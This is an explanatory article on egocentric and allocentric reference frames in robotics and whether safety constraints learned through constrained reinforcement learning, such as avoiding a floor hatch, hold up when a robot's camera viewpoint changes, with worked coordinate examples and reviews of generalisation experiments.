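# Egocentric and allocentric perception and the robustness of learned safety constraints

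## What are egocentric and allocentric views, and what is a learned safety constraint?

An egocentric description locates things relative to the observer's own body ("two metres ahead of me"). An allocentric description locates them relative to the world or its landmarks ("two metres north of the pillar"), so it stays true wherever the observer goes. Researchers who study how people and animals find their way have long used this distinction. It also matters in robotics, because a robot can see through a camera on its own body or one elsewhere in the room. Robots can learn in training to keep away from things that would do damage, but it isn't obvious whether they still keep away when the view changes, which matters for safety.

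Suppose a wheeled robot has to cross a room with an open hatch in the floor. In the picture from its front camera, the hatch is straight ahead and gets larger as the robot approaches. If the robot turns left, the hatch moves to the right and then out of the picture. In the picture from a second camera, fixed to the ceiling, the hatch stays still and the robot moves across the floor. Suppose the robot has learned to go round the hatch over thousands of practice crossings, using only the front camera, and someone then connects it to the ceiling camera instead. The hatch has not moved, but the robot's controller now receives completely different numbers.

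### Frames, cameras and what is in view

A reference frame is an origin and a set of axes to measure from. In an egocentric frame, the origin is on the agent (a robot, simulated body or animal that perceives and acts), and the axes turn when the agent turns. In an allocentric frame, the origin and axes are fixed to the world.

Klatzky (1998), in *Allocentric and Egocentric Spatial Representations*, remarked that the literature often distinguished the two terms without defining them well, and gave "exocentric" and "geocentric" as other names for allocentric. A description can also depend on an observer's position without mentioning an observer. Filimon (2015), in *Are All Spatial Reference Frames Egocentric?*, gives the example of a window "left of the door", which is correct only from outside the house, because from inside the window is to the right. Filimon also argues that brains may have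 no truly allocentric frame, a dispute that is partly about place cells and other spatial neurons. The matter is simpler for a robot, because a programmer can give it an allocentric frame by choosing an origin on the floor and two axes.

In robotics, more confusion comes from using "egocentric" and "allocentric" for both cameras and coordinates. A camera outside the body is better called exocentric, a term that describes only its position. Such a camera can still supply egocentric coordinates. In a worked example in Columbia University's *Coordinate Frames and Transforms*, a camera separate from the robot overlooks a workbench and sees both the base of a robot arm and a cube. The notes use these two observations to calculate the cube's position in the robot's own frame, which is (11, 10, 1) relative to its base.

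Some exocentric cameras also move. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated tasks for testing safe robot learning, offers an "egocentric" view from a camera on the agent and an "allocentric" view from a camera outside it. The outside camera stays fixed over a small arena in one task, follows the agent from above at an angle in another, and follows it from the side in a third. When the camera moves with the agent, a hazard's position in the picture depends on where the agent is, which an allocentric frame is supposed to avoid. So a result for the "allocentric" view in one *CRAX* task may not hold in another.

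Sensors also differ in how much they capture. The front camera misses whatever is behind the robot. The ceiling camera usually covers the whole floor, though a table can hide the hatch from it. Partial observability means that a single observation leaves out part of the state of the world. It often accompanies an egocentric view, but it doesn't have to. For example, a laser scanner on the robot that sweeps a full circle measures body-relative distances in every direction. Replacing a front camera with a ceiling camera changes the frame, the position and the coverage together, so if the robot then has fewer accidents, the change of frame may not have contributed.

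### From room coordinates to body coordinates

For positions, as opposed to pictures, going from one frame to the other takes a subtraction and a rotation. Lay a grid over the room in metres, with x running east and y running north. The robot stands at (4, 3) and faces north. The hatch is at (4, 5). The hatch's position relative to the robot's body is

p_rel = R(−φ)(p_object − p_agent)

Here p_object and p_agent are positions on the room's grid, φ is the robot's heading, measured counter-clockwise from east (so north is 90°), and R(θ) is a rotation by the angle θ, which takes a point (x, y) to (x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ). In the result, the first number is the distance ahead and the second is the distance to the left. These conventions are from Open Robotics' *Standard Units of Measure and Coordinate Conventions*, a reference for the robot software ROS.

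The subtraction gives (4, 5) − (4, 3) = (0, 2), so the hatch is two metres north of the robot. The rotation by −90° then accounts for the robot's heading. The cosine of −90° is 0 and the sine is −1, so (0, 2) becomes (2, 0), which is two metres straight ahead. If the robot had faced east, φ would be 0 and the rotation would change nothing, so the hatch would be at (0, 2), two metres to the robot's left.

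The formula p_object = p_agent + R(φ) p_rel converts egocentric coordinates back to allocentric ones. Rotating (2, 0) by 90° gives (0, 2), and adding the robot's position, (4, 3), gives the hatch's position, (4, 5). This conversion requires the robot's position and heading, which (2, 0) alone doesn't contain. A hatch in front of a robot in any other room could have the same egocentric coordinates. Only some safety rules work without that missing information.

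The arithmetic is easy, but p_agent and φ, which together make up the robot's pose, are hard to know. Sprague (2023), in *Coordinate Frames*, a chapter for robotics students, describes a robot that has spotted a teapot one metre in front of its camera and must tell a user where in the room it is. The robot needs the teapot's position relative to the camera, the camera's pose on the robot, and its own pose in the room. An error in any of them carries over into the answer. If the robot with the hatch ahead of it takes its heading to be 100° when it is really 90°, the formula puts the hatch at about (1.97, −0.35), roughly 35 centimetres to the right of its true position, an error that could be enough to put a wheel over the edge.

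Pose estimates also go wrong in characteristic ways. Open Robotics' *Coordinate Frames for Mobile Platforms* defines two world-fixed frames for a moving robot. In the "odom" frame, which typically comes from wheel or camera measurements of the robot's own motion, the estimated pose changes smoothly but drifts without limit. In the "map" frame, the robot keeps correcting its estimated position using sensor data. This removes the drift but causes sudden jumps, which make "map" a poor frame for local sensing and acting, according to the document. Dodging a hatch is a local task of this kind, and it needs no pose estimate if a sensor on the body directly measures that the hatch is two metres ahead.

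A robot's commands also have a frame of reference. "Turn left" is an egocentric action and "go north" is an allocentric one. If a robot takes left and right commands but gets its images from the ceiling camera, the safe command depends on which way the robot is pointing, and the controller has to work that out from the image. A controller that learns from raw images isn't given a formula for converting between the two frames, so it has to learn an equivalent or rely on cues that happened to work in training.

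### A limit that exists only as a habit

The controller is a policy, a learned function that maps observations to actions, now usually a neural network. Reinforcement learning trains it by trial and error. After each action the agent gets a reward, a number that here measures progress towards the far door. Safe reinforcement learning adds a cost, a separate number that measures harm, for example 1 for every moment the robot has a wheel over the hatch. In CRAX, the hazard costs are either a fixed amount for hitting a solid obstacle or an amount that grows as the agent moves deeper into a danger zone. Other costs penalise speeding or leaving a permitted area.

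The standard way to combine the two numbers is the constrained Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states of the world, the possible actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, the reward r, the cost c, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later events count for less, and a threshold d. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.) The task is to find the policy π that achieves

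the highest J_r(π), subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_c(π) is the expected value of the sum of γ^t c(s_t, a_t) over all time steps t, and J_r(π) is the same sum with reward in place of cost.

Algorithms typically solve this by penalising harm. In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy maximises J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), while a second process adjusts the penalty weight λ, which can't go below zero. As long as the robot's cost J_c(π) exceeds the threshold d, λ rises, and eventually the detour round the hatch scores higher than the shorter path. Once the cost is below d, λ falls again and shorter paths near the edge score somewhat better.

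The constraint limits only the expected cost, so a policy can satisfy it and still sometimes enter the hazard. With no discounting and d set at 1, a policy that crosses cleanly nine times out of ten and spends ten moments over the hatch on the tenth crossing has an average cost of exactly 1, which satisfies the constraint. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) accordingly describes the guarantee as only statistical. Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe when its cost per episode stays below 25, which is a sensible yardstick for comparing algorithms but doesn't require the policy to avoid the hazard entirely.

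After training, the multiplier λ is no longer used. The trained policy is a function from observations to actions, and the "constraint" is a regularity in its behaviour. For example, it steers round a hatch when it observes one ahead. A learned safety constraint is therefore a limit on harmful outcomes that a policy acquired in training and that no separate mechanism enforces. No line of code contains the rule, so nothing raises an alarm if the policy stops following it on a new kind of input.

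A safety filter instead checks actions at every step while the robot is running. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) divides it into a monitor that checks each proposed action, a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, and an intervention scheme that overrides the proposal when the monitor flags it. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, regards constrained policies and safety filters as complementary, since a constrained policy proposes fewer unsafe actions and a filter stops those that remain.

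The robot may also be entirely safe with a safety filter on and have no learned constraint at all. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) analyses a policy that trains with a filter always in place. When the policy proposes to drive into the hatch, the filter substitutes a safe action, and the policy receives the reward for that action. The unsafe proposal is never penalised, so nothing trains the policy to avoid the hatch.

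Viewpoint also matters for filters, because the monitor needs the hatch's position. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists up-to-date state estimates with justified error bounds among a filter's requirements. But changing the camera that feeds the policy doesn't affect a filter with its own source of position data, though it can affect a learned constraint.

### What can change after training

The term "generalisation" can cover three different kinds of change. First, the surroundings can change while the frame stays the same, as when the same front camera views another room or a hatch in another place. Second, the camera can move but remain the same kind of camera. If a technician remounts the front camera and leaves it turned 10° to the left, the hatch's apparent position shifts by 35 centimetres, as it did with the heading error above. Third, the input can switch from one frame to the other.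 For a policy that learned from body coordinates, (2, 0) means that the hatch is two metres ahead. If it instead receives the room coordinates (4, 5), with no signal that the frame has changed, it treats the hatch as four metres ahead and five to the left, which is far enough off to ignore, so it drives on.

In a partially observable decision process, the policy doesn't receive the state itself, only the output of an observation function that turns each state into sensor readings. New surroundings change which states occur, whereas a moved camera or a switch of frame changes the observation function and leaves the hatch, the physics and the consequences of falling in unchanged. Researchers don't always separate these two kinds of change. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) mention a benchmark in which one set of parameters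 controls both object colours and camera angle. They stress that generalisation is a class of problems and that each study should specify which one it addresses.

Zero-shot transfer means using a policy in new conditions with no further training; Kirk and colleagues also rule out any data from the test environments. Sim-to-real transfer means training a policy in simulation and then running it on a physical robot. It isn't always zero-shot, because some methods use data from the real robot. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) split the mismatch between simulator and world mainly into a dynamics gap, where things move differently, and a perception gap, where the same state produces different sensor readings. A change of viewpoint resembles the perception gap, but viewpoint changes and sim-to-real transfer can each occur without the other.

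Aljalbout and colleagues measure the success of a transfer by the difference in expected reward between the two settings, which leaves out cost. If the reward doesn't count clipping the hatch, a robot could reach the far door just as often after a change of camera, clip the hatch twice as often on the way, and still show a gap of zero. A test of a safety constraint should compare J_c under the old view and under the new one. Even that can mislead, because a robot that falls in equally often with both cameras shows no gap, and neither does one that never leaves its starting point. The comparison is meaningful only alongside the cost and the reward themselves.

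## Which safety rules could survive a change of viewpoint?

Some rules can't carry over to a new view, however good the training, because the view lacks information the rule depends on. We can identify these rules before running any robot.

Let s be the full state of the room: the positions of the robot, the hatch and everything else. In training the policy received the observation f(s), say from the front camera. After the switch it receives g(s), say from the ceiling camera. It is certain to act as it did before only if two conditions hold. The new observation has to contain enough to work out the old one, which means that there is a function h with

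f(s) = h(g(s)) for every state s that can occur

Either a program that processes the policy's input or the policy's own network has to compute h. The policy π then chooses π(h(g(s))), which equals π(f(s)), the action it learned.

The function h exists unless two states give the same picture in the new view but different pictures in the old one. For such a pair, h would have to return two different answers for one input, which no function can do. h may exist in one direction but not the other. A ceiling camera with a clear view shows both the robot and the hatch, so its picture is enough to calculate that the hatch is two metres ahead of the robot. In the other direction, no h can turn (2, 0) alone into room coordinates.

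The policy needs only the part of f(s) that its action depends on. A robot that can no longer see the colour of the walls can still avoid a hatch. *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?* (2024) makes a similar point about reward, that an incomplete view does not lower the best achievable reward if some strategy based on it does as well as the best strategy with full information.

### A missing hatch and a missing conversion

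Suppose a table hides the hatch from the ceiling camera. The ceiling picture is then the same whether there is a hatch or solid floor beside the table, while the front camera would show the difference. No h exists, and further training on single ceiling pictures can't create one. *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?* gives a small example of the same problem. An agent on a line has to reach a goal, and two of its possible positions look identical but need different moves. A fixed rule that chooses a move from the current observation fails from at least one of them.

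A policy can also fail when its input contains all the information it needs. Sevincel (2026), in *What Symmetry Buys a Learned Motion Planner*, trained two versions of the same neural network to plan paths for a small sphere through a space with forty obstacles. One received world coordinates. The other received coordinates in a frame with its origin halfway between the start and the goal and its first axis along the line between them. This second frame can be calculated from the world coordinates. Yet on 500 problems in unseen environments, only 14.6% of the world-frame network's paths were free of collisions, compared with 51.1% for the other network and 15.6% for straight lines from start to goal. Sevincel also fed the start and goal into the part of the world-frame network that processes obstacles, without changing the frame, but this raised the collision-free rate by only one percentage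 point.

Each network used the same frame in training and testing, so the experiment measured collisions but not the effect of switching views. It is still good evidence that a network can have all the information it needs without learning the conversion.

Charniak (2020), in *Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes*, shows how a lesson learned in one position can fail to carry over to another. An agent moves around a 7 × 7 grid with walls round the edge, and the network receives the grid as a list of 49 cells, each with its own weights. When the agent learns in row 2 not to step left into the wall, training changes the weights for cell 15, where it is standing. In row 4 the agent stands in cell 29, whose weights encode little or nothing about the wall. Charniak then redrew the grid with the agent always at the centre and enough padding to keep the whole grid in view. The agent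 is now always in cell 60 and a wall immediately to its left is always in cell 59, so what it learns in one row applies in every other.

After training on 16 games, the agent with the fixed grid still gave 12% of its probability to plainly wrong moves, such as walking into an adjacent wall, while the agent with the centred grid gave them 3%. An untrained agent gives them about 22%. Both grids showed the whole room, so the difference can't come from one agent having seen more than the other. However, hitting a wall only wasted a move, so the experiment didn't test safety, and Charniak didn't switch frames after training.

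### Why relative coordinates stay the same

A body-relative rule, such as "keep one metre from the hatch", depends only on where things are relative to the agent. It can apply anywhere because relative coordinates don't change when the agent and everything around it move together. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) proves this for positions and velocities, and tests relative coordinates in Atari games and a simulated game of tag.

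The conversion formula is p_rel = R(−φ)(p_object − p_agent). Rotating the entire scene, robot included, by an angle α about the room's origin and then shifting it by b changes every position p to R(α)p + b and the robot's heading φ to φ + α.

1. The new difference between object and agent is (R(α)p_object + b) − (R(α)p_agent + b). The shift b cancels, which leaves R(α)(p_object − p_agent).
2. The formula now rotates this by −(φ + α), which is the same as rotating by −α and then by −φ. The result is R(−φ)R(−α)R(α)(p_object − p_agent).
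3. Turning by α and then by −α changes nothing, so what remains is R(−φ)(p_object − p_agent), the original p_rel.

Shifting everything in the running example by (10, 0) moves the robot from (4, 3) to (14, 3) and the hatch from (4, 5) to (14, 5). The difference is still (0, 2) and the robot still faces north, so the hatch is still at (2, 0) in body coordinates. Rotating the original scene a quarter turn to the left about the room's origin moves the robot to (−3, 4), facing west, and the hatch to (−5, 4). The difference is now (−2, 0), and rotating it by −180° gives body coordinates of (2, 0) again.

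This property is called invariance. A policy that receives only relative coordinates has the same input in all three scenes, so it responds in the same way. This holds only if the robot and the hatch move together. If only the robot rolls forward a metre, (2, 0) correctly becomes (1, 0). The proof covers only coordinates, and a real front camera in the shifted room might record different light or a different floor.

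### What relative coordinates leave out

A place-bound rule is tied to a location in the world. Suppose people work in the eastern part of the building and the robot must never go beyond x = 8. In the original scene the robot is at x = 4, which is allowed. In the shifted scene it is at x = 14, six metres inside the forbidden area, and should turn back. Its input is (2, 0) in both scenes, so the policy responds the same way in both, and that response is wrong in one of them.

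Researchers call it perceptual aliasing when different places look the same. *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* gives the example of a robot that leaves an office and ends up in one of two places. Both look like "hall", but the robot must take a different action in each to get to the printer.

*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2023) proves a lower limit on the error of a network that has to give the same answer for a scene and all its shifted copies. At best, the network gives the answer that is right most often and is wrong in all the other cases. Suppose the robot meets a hatch two metres ahead in 100 places, 70 west of the line and 30 east of it. An invariant network that labels each place "allowed" or "forbidden" makes at least 30 mistakes. If it answers "allowed", all 30 are in the area where people work. A heavy penalty for trespassing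 could change the answer to "forbidden", but then the robot also stays out of the 70 places where it should go. A bigger network doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes a network that can represent any function compatible with the invariance.

Training may not reveal the problem. If the robot only ever practised west of the line, every example is labelled "allowed" and the invariant network fits them all. Wang, Zhu and colleagues call a symmetry "extrinsic" when it links the training scenes to scenes that never occur in the data. According to *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022), an extrinsic symmetry may even help learning, but a symmetry that contradicts the true rule always harms it. So a designer could see better training results, conclude that relative coordinates were the right choice, and discover the boundary only when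 the robot crosses it.

Even a rule about obstacles can become tied to a particular place if the observation leaves the obstacle out. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the input includes the agent and its goal but not a fixed obstacle nearby. Rotating the agent, its goal and a safe action together by 90° can make the agent hit the obstacle, because the obstacle hasn't moved.

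The resulting errors can also spread well beyond the obstacle, because reinforcement learning estimates an action's value partly from the values of later actions. Chang and colleagues prove that the error in these estimates is at most the largest local error bound divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. A γ of 0.99 therefore allows an error 100 times as large as that local bound. To address this, they train two models to predict what happens next, only one of which has to treat rotated scenes alike. Where the two models disagree strongly, the agent uses a policy without built-in symmetry.

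### Ways to put the location back

*EDGI* (2023), a planning method for simulated robots and other agents, builds the symmetry into the network and supplies whatever breaks the symmetry as an extra input. This is a sensible general approach. For the rule about x = 8, the extra input has to show where the robot is.

The obvious choice is an estimate of the robot's position. Some observations called "egocentric" already include one. In *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* (2022), agents with egocentric observations still receive their own position and orientation in the global frame. With that input they could follow a place-bound rule, but the invariance proof no longer covers them. In *A Practical Guide for Incorporating Symmetry in Diffusion Policy*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) accept the same trade-off for a robot arm with a camera on its gripper. They keep the gripper's world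 pose in the input because it is useful, and acknowledge that this makes the invariance only approximate. The trade-off seems harder to accept for a safety rule, because a policy that receives the robot's position may tie its avoidance of hatches to the places where it practised, and the position estimate can drift or jump.

A landmark can replace the estimate. Suppose a red post stands on the boundary at (8, 6) and a blue one at (8, 9). For a robot at (4, 3), facing north, the posts have body coordinates (3, −4) and (6, −4), so both are four metres to its right. The boundary is the line through the posts, and their colours show which side of it the robot is on. The rule "never go beyond x = 8" can therefore be restated in body-relative terms as "never cross the line through the posts". If the robot and hatch move ten metres east and the posts stay behind, the posts are now six metres to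 the robot's left, so the two scenes no longer look identical. Derstroff and colleagues, whose relative coordinates discard the agent's absolute position, found that this loss was harmless in most of their environments, where fixed objects could serve as landmarks. However, if someone moves the posts, the boundary in the robot's rule moves with them.

Without landmarks in view, the robot can still use memory. *Space is a latent sequence* (Raju, Guntupalli and colleagues, 2022) presents a model of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. The model learns maps from a sequence of egocentric views and movements, without any coordinates. When the same view occurs in different contexts, the model can give it several hidden states. For example, if view D leads to E after A or B, but to F after C, the model keeps two versions of D. In a simulated room with a uniform interior,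 where many positions looked alike, it learned four hidden states for each location, one for each direction the agent could face. A policy that received these states could in principle learn a rule about a particular place, although the paper doesn't test safety rules.

Memory helps only if something in the history differs. *Symmetry-aware Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Assembly under Partial Observability* (2024), which studies a robot that inserts pegs into holes, applies the symmetry to whole histories. If everything the robot has observed and done is transformed, its next action should be transformed in the same way. A policy with this property treats a shifted history like the original. If the robot starts ten metres further east and everything along the way looks the same, its memory is also the same, so it crosses the line.

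### Actions have to turn with the scene

An invariant observation can cause an accident if the actions are in the world's frame. Suppose the robot has to move one metre to its left to get round the hatch. In the original scene the robot faces north, so left is west, and a policy with compass commands learns to output "go west" when the input is (2, 0). After the quarter turn, the robot faces west and the hatch is two metres in front of it. The input is still (2, 0), so the policy still outputs "go west", and the robot drives into the hatch.

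The correct command is now "go south", because the action has to turn with the scene. This property is called equivariance. If g stands for a rotation of the whole scene s, an invariant policy satisfies π(gs) = π(s) and an equivariant one satisfies π(gs) = gπ(s). To get an equivariant policy from relative coordinates, let the network choose an action in the body's frame and then rotate it into the world's frame:

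a_world = R(φ) a_rel

A move of one metre to the robot's left is a_rel = (0, 1). When the robot faces north (φ = 90°), a_world is (−1, 0), or west. When it faces west (φ = 180°), a_world is (0, −1), or south. If the action is a destination instead of a direction, the calculation must also add the robot's position. *Canonical Policy* (2025) and Sevincel both include a similar step, where the network works in a standard frame and a fixed calculation converts its output back to the world frame.

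Wang, Hu and colleagues prove the general result for robot grippers. When the scene turns, target poses in the world's frame change, but targets relative to the gripper's current pose stay the same. A policy that uses a camera on the gripper and relative targets is therefore equivariant overall, as long as the network doesn't also use the gripper's world pose. A robot that accepts "turn left" directly needs neither this rotation nor the heading estimate. For other robots, a 10° error in the estimated heading turns every command by 10°.

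Charniak's centred grid solved only half of this problem, because it kept the agent in the middle but did not turn with it. An agent that learned not to step into a wall on the right therefore learned nothing about a wall on the left. Charniak then built rotations and mirror images into the network. After training on a single game, the new agent completed 89% of unseen games, compared with 35% for the centred grid alone.

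### Hazards out of sight

With a front camera, the robot loses sight of the hatch after a quarter turn to the left. The hatch is now at (0, −2), two metres to the robot's right, and the picture shows only floor. A policy that responds only to the current picture must act as it would in a room with no hatch. *Perseus* (2011), a planning method for partially observable tasks, starts from the premise that agents in this position need some form of memory. The recoverability condition then applies to the whole history, so the policy can still act correctly if the hatch's position can be worked out from earlier pictures and the robot's movements since.

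The calculation doesn't require a position in the room. If the robot moves by d, measured in its body frame before the move, and then turns by Δφ, the remembered position becomes

p_rel,new = R(−Δφ)(p_rel − d)

A quarter turn to the left moves the hatch from (2, 0) to (0, −2) in the robot's coordinates. If the robot then drives two metres forward, the hatch is at (−2, −2), two metres behind it and two to the right. Errors in the remembered position build up only from the last sighting. If the robot mismeasures its quarter turn by 5°, the remembered hatch is about 17 centimetres from the real one. The robot can't remember a hatch that was already behind it when someone switched it on, and its memory goes out of date if the hazard is a person who walks about. It would help if the robot could at least distinguish empty floor from floor it hasn't observed. The simulated agents in *Perspective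 Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) receive a separate grid that marks which areas are in view, and a cautious policy could use such a grid to slow down near areas that aren't.

This makes a switch from the ceiling camera to the front camera especially risky. A policy trained with the hatch in every picture never had to remember it. Even a perfect conversion of the current picture can't fix that, unless the converter also tracks the hatch and keeps reporting its position.

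The table lists what each kind of rule needs, for a robot that takes egocentric commands such as "turn left".

| Rule | Egocentric observation | Allocentric observation |
|---|---|---|
| Body-relative, hazard in view ("keep one metre from the hatch") | Nothing more | The robot's own position and heading, and a conversion that a program performs or the policy has learned |
| Body-relative, hazard out of view | Memory of the hazard's relative position, updated as the robot moves | The same position, heading and conversion, plus memory of the hazard's room coordinates, which stay valid while the hazard stays put |
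| Place-bound ("never go beyond x = 8") | A position estimate, landmarks that mark the boundary, or memory of the route from a known place | The robot's own position, and its heading to choose the right turn |

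## Do agents that see from their own position generalise better?

Relative coordinates give a policy the same input whenever the robot and the hatch move together, so a robot that has learned to go round one hatch should be able to go round the next. In experiments with simulated agents, a view centred on the agent usually improves performance in new situations, though by widely varying amounts and with some clear exceptions. These experiments count games won, instructions followed or points scored. They don't measure safety, and an agent could do better on all of these counts while causing more damage. Most of the experiments also keep the same view from training to testing and change something else, such as the level or the instruction.

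### Centring the view on the agent

In an early and much-cited study, *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) trained agents to follow commands such as "put the picture frame on the bed". In training, the agents learned to lift ten objects but to put only three of them on the bed. The test was whether they could put the other seven there without further practice. In one version of the task, the room was a 9 × 9 grid. The agent moved up, down, left or right, picked up an object by stepping onto it and delivered it by stepping onto the bed.

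Agents with a fixed overhead view of the whole room had an accuracy of 0.99 on the training commands but only 0.40 on the new ones. Hill and colleagues then replaced this view with a 5 × 5 window always centred on the agent. Training accuracy fell slightly, to 0.93, but accuracy on the new commands rose to 0.60. Agents with a first-person view of a simulated 3D room reached 0.63, so centring the view closed most of the gap between the flat grid and the 3D room. However, each condition had only five agents, and their results varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.14 for both grid views. The difference between 0.40 and 0.60 was only just statistically significant.

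The small window also hid much of the room, and having to remember what they can't see might by itself lead agents to learn more robust habits. To check this, Hill and colleagues trained agents with a centred window twice the size of the room, which kept everything in view. Test accuracy was 0.64, so partial observability doesn't explain the improvement. The control is slightly imperfect because the bigger window required a somewhat coarser picture, and Hill and colleagues reported no score for the fixed-view agents they trained at that resolution.

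Another possibility was that the agents with the fixed view lost track of where they were, because a carried object covered the agent in the picture. Making the agent visible behind the object didn't help. Test accuracy was 0.38, compared with 0.42 when the agent was hidden. Hill and colleagues concluded that the egocentric view probably helps because the agent is always in the same place in the picture, which makes the picture easier to interpret.

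In Charniak's 7 × 7 grid, centring the agent reduced the probability of plainly wrong moves, and it had a larger effect on the share of games completed. Every test game placed the goal in a cell that had never held it in training. After training on 16 games, the agent with the fixed grid completed 28% of the test games, and the agent with the centred grid completed 90%. In the games they completed, the fixed-grid agent took about 15 more steps than necessary, and the centred-grid agent took about two more.

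The centred view helped much less when the agents had little training. After one training game, the fixed-grid agent completed 18% of the test games and the centred agent 35%, and they gave plainly wrong moves almost the same probability, 18% and 16%. With 16 training games instead of one, the fixed-grid agent's completion rate rose by ten percentage points and the centred agent's by 55. So the main advantage of the centred grid was that practice in one part of the room carried over to the others. A robot with a body-centred view would presumably still need to practise with more than one hatch.

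### Turning and cropping the picture

Both of these grids kept north at the top. Ye, Khalifa and colleagues, in *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization*, also turned the picture so that the player's character always faced up. They tested every workable combination of centring the picture on the character, rotating it to match the character's heading, and cropping it to the immediate surroundings. Whenever they rotated the picture, they rotated the agent's commands back before the game carried them out. An agent with body-relative actions needs the same conversion in a world with compass directions.

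The agents played four games. In *Zelda*, the character has to fetch a key and reach a door without touching enemies. *Simple Zelda* removes the enemies and walls, and always places the key and door to the character's left in training and to its right in the test. In *Boulderdash*, the character collects diamonds among falling rocks. In *Solarfox*, a spaceship that never stops moving has to collect diamonds without hitting the borders or enemy bullets. In every game except *Simple Zelda*, the agents trained on only five levels. The table gives the percentage of wins on unseen levels.

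| View | *Simple Zelda* | *Zelda* | *Boulderdash* | *Solarfox* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, fixed | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 49.0 |
| Rotated | 70.5 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Centred | 3.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 86.1 |
| Centred and rotated | 49.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 55.1 |
| Centred and cropped | 14.9 | 5.2 | 0.8 | 90.7 |
| Centred, cropped and rotated | 62.9 | 22.0 | 1.0 | 86.4 |

In *Simple Zelda*, the agent needed a rotated view to generalise. With the fixed view, it had learned to go left, which won every training level but no test levels. With rotation, a key on the left and a key on the right look alike once the character has turned towards them. But in *Solarfox*, an agent with rotation and no centring won only 1.5% of unseen levels. It also learned the training levels badly, winning 29.5% of them compared with 87.7% for the original view. Ye and colleagues suggest that rotation alone made it harder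 to work out how far the ship was from the borders, bullets and diamonds.

*Solarfox* comes closest to testing hazard avoidance, since hitting a border or a bullet loses the game. Centring raised the win rate from 49% to 86%. But a win also requires collecting every diamond, so the win rate doesn't show how many of the remaining games ended in a crash.

In *Zelda*, all three changes together raised the win rate on unseen levels from almost zero to only 22%. In *Boulderdash*, none of the changes helped. The agents won at most 30% of the training levels, and a better view can't help an agent generalise a skill it hasn't learned. Ye and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning from a fixed outside view generally fails to produce policies that generalise. That seems too strong, because their own fixed-view agent won about half of the unseen *Solarfox* levels.

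The agents that Ye and colleagues trained on *Simple Zelda* at first barely won any test levels, even with the picture centred, cropped and rotated. They failed because the character's pixels looked slightly different depending on which way it was facing in the original game, and the agents had learned to infer direction from them. Ye and colleagues had to replace the character with a plain square. A robot's front camera could pick up similar clues, such as sunlight that always comes from the same side of the building. A policy that relies on such clues can tie its behaviour to the training room even though nobody gave it a position or a heading.

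Cropping creates a safety risk because it removes distant hazards from view. It worked in *Zelda* and *Solarfox* because most of what mattered was close to the agent. Ye and colleagues warn that it could fail in a game where an enemy outside the cropped view grows stronger until the agent deals with it.

### Shifting the scene after training

The experiments described so far tested agents in new levels or with new goals. Derstroff and colleagues proved that relative coordinates stay the same when the whole scene moves. They also moved the scene after training and measured how much of their score the agents kept. Their coordinates, called ORCA (Object-Relative Coordinates fixed to Anchor), give every other object's position and velocity relative to an anchor object, which in the Atari games was usually the player's character. Their agent, ORBiT, feeds these coordinates to a transformer, a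 type of neural network that relates every item in a list to every other. For comparison, they trained the same transformer on absolute screen coordinates, a simpler network on both kinds of coordinates, and a network on the screen's pixels.

The agents trained on 13 Atari games, with five training runs for each method. Derstroff and colleagues scaled the scores so that 0 is random play and 1 is human level. With absolute coordinates, the transformer scored 0.54, below the pixel agent's 0.69, even though it received the exact position of every object. Relative coordinates raised its score to 1.10. In these tests, the view was the same as in training.

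Two further tests changed something after training. For the first, Derstroff and colleagues trimmed a random part of the empty border around the picture, which moved the whole game within the frame without cutting any of it off. For agents that received coordinates, they added the same offset to every object. The second test used HackAtari, a collection of modified Atari games. Each test covered ten games, and the measure was the share of the score that an agent kept:

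(score after the change − lowest possible score) / (original score − lowest possible score)

In *Pong*, for example, scores run from −21 to 21. The pixel agent scored 17 in the original game and −19 after the shift, so it kept 2 of its 38 points above the minimum, or about 5%. The table shows the overall results.

| Agent | Original score (human = 1) | Loss after shift | Loss in modified games |
|---|---|---|---|
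| Pixels | 0.69 | 88% | 7% |
| Simple network, absolute coordinates | 0.62 | 44% | 62% |
| Simple network, relative coordinates | 0.77 | 5% | 7% |
| Transformer, absolute coordinates | 0.54 | 50% | 30% |
| Transformer, relative coordinates (ORBiT) | 1.10 | about 1% | 4% |

The shift doesn't change relative coordinates, so the small losses of the two relative agents are chance variation between games. Of the experiments in this section, this test comes closest to moving a camera. It resembles sliding a ceiling camera sideways without turning or tilting it. Derstroff and colleagues read the objects' positions directly from the game's memory, whereas a robot would first have to find the hatch in the image.

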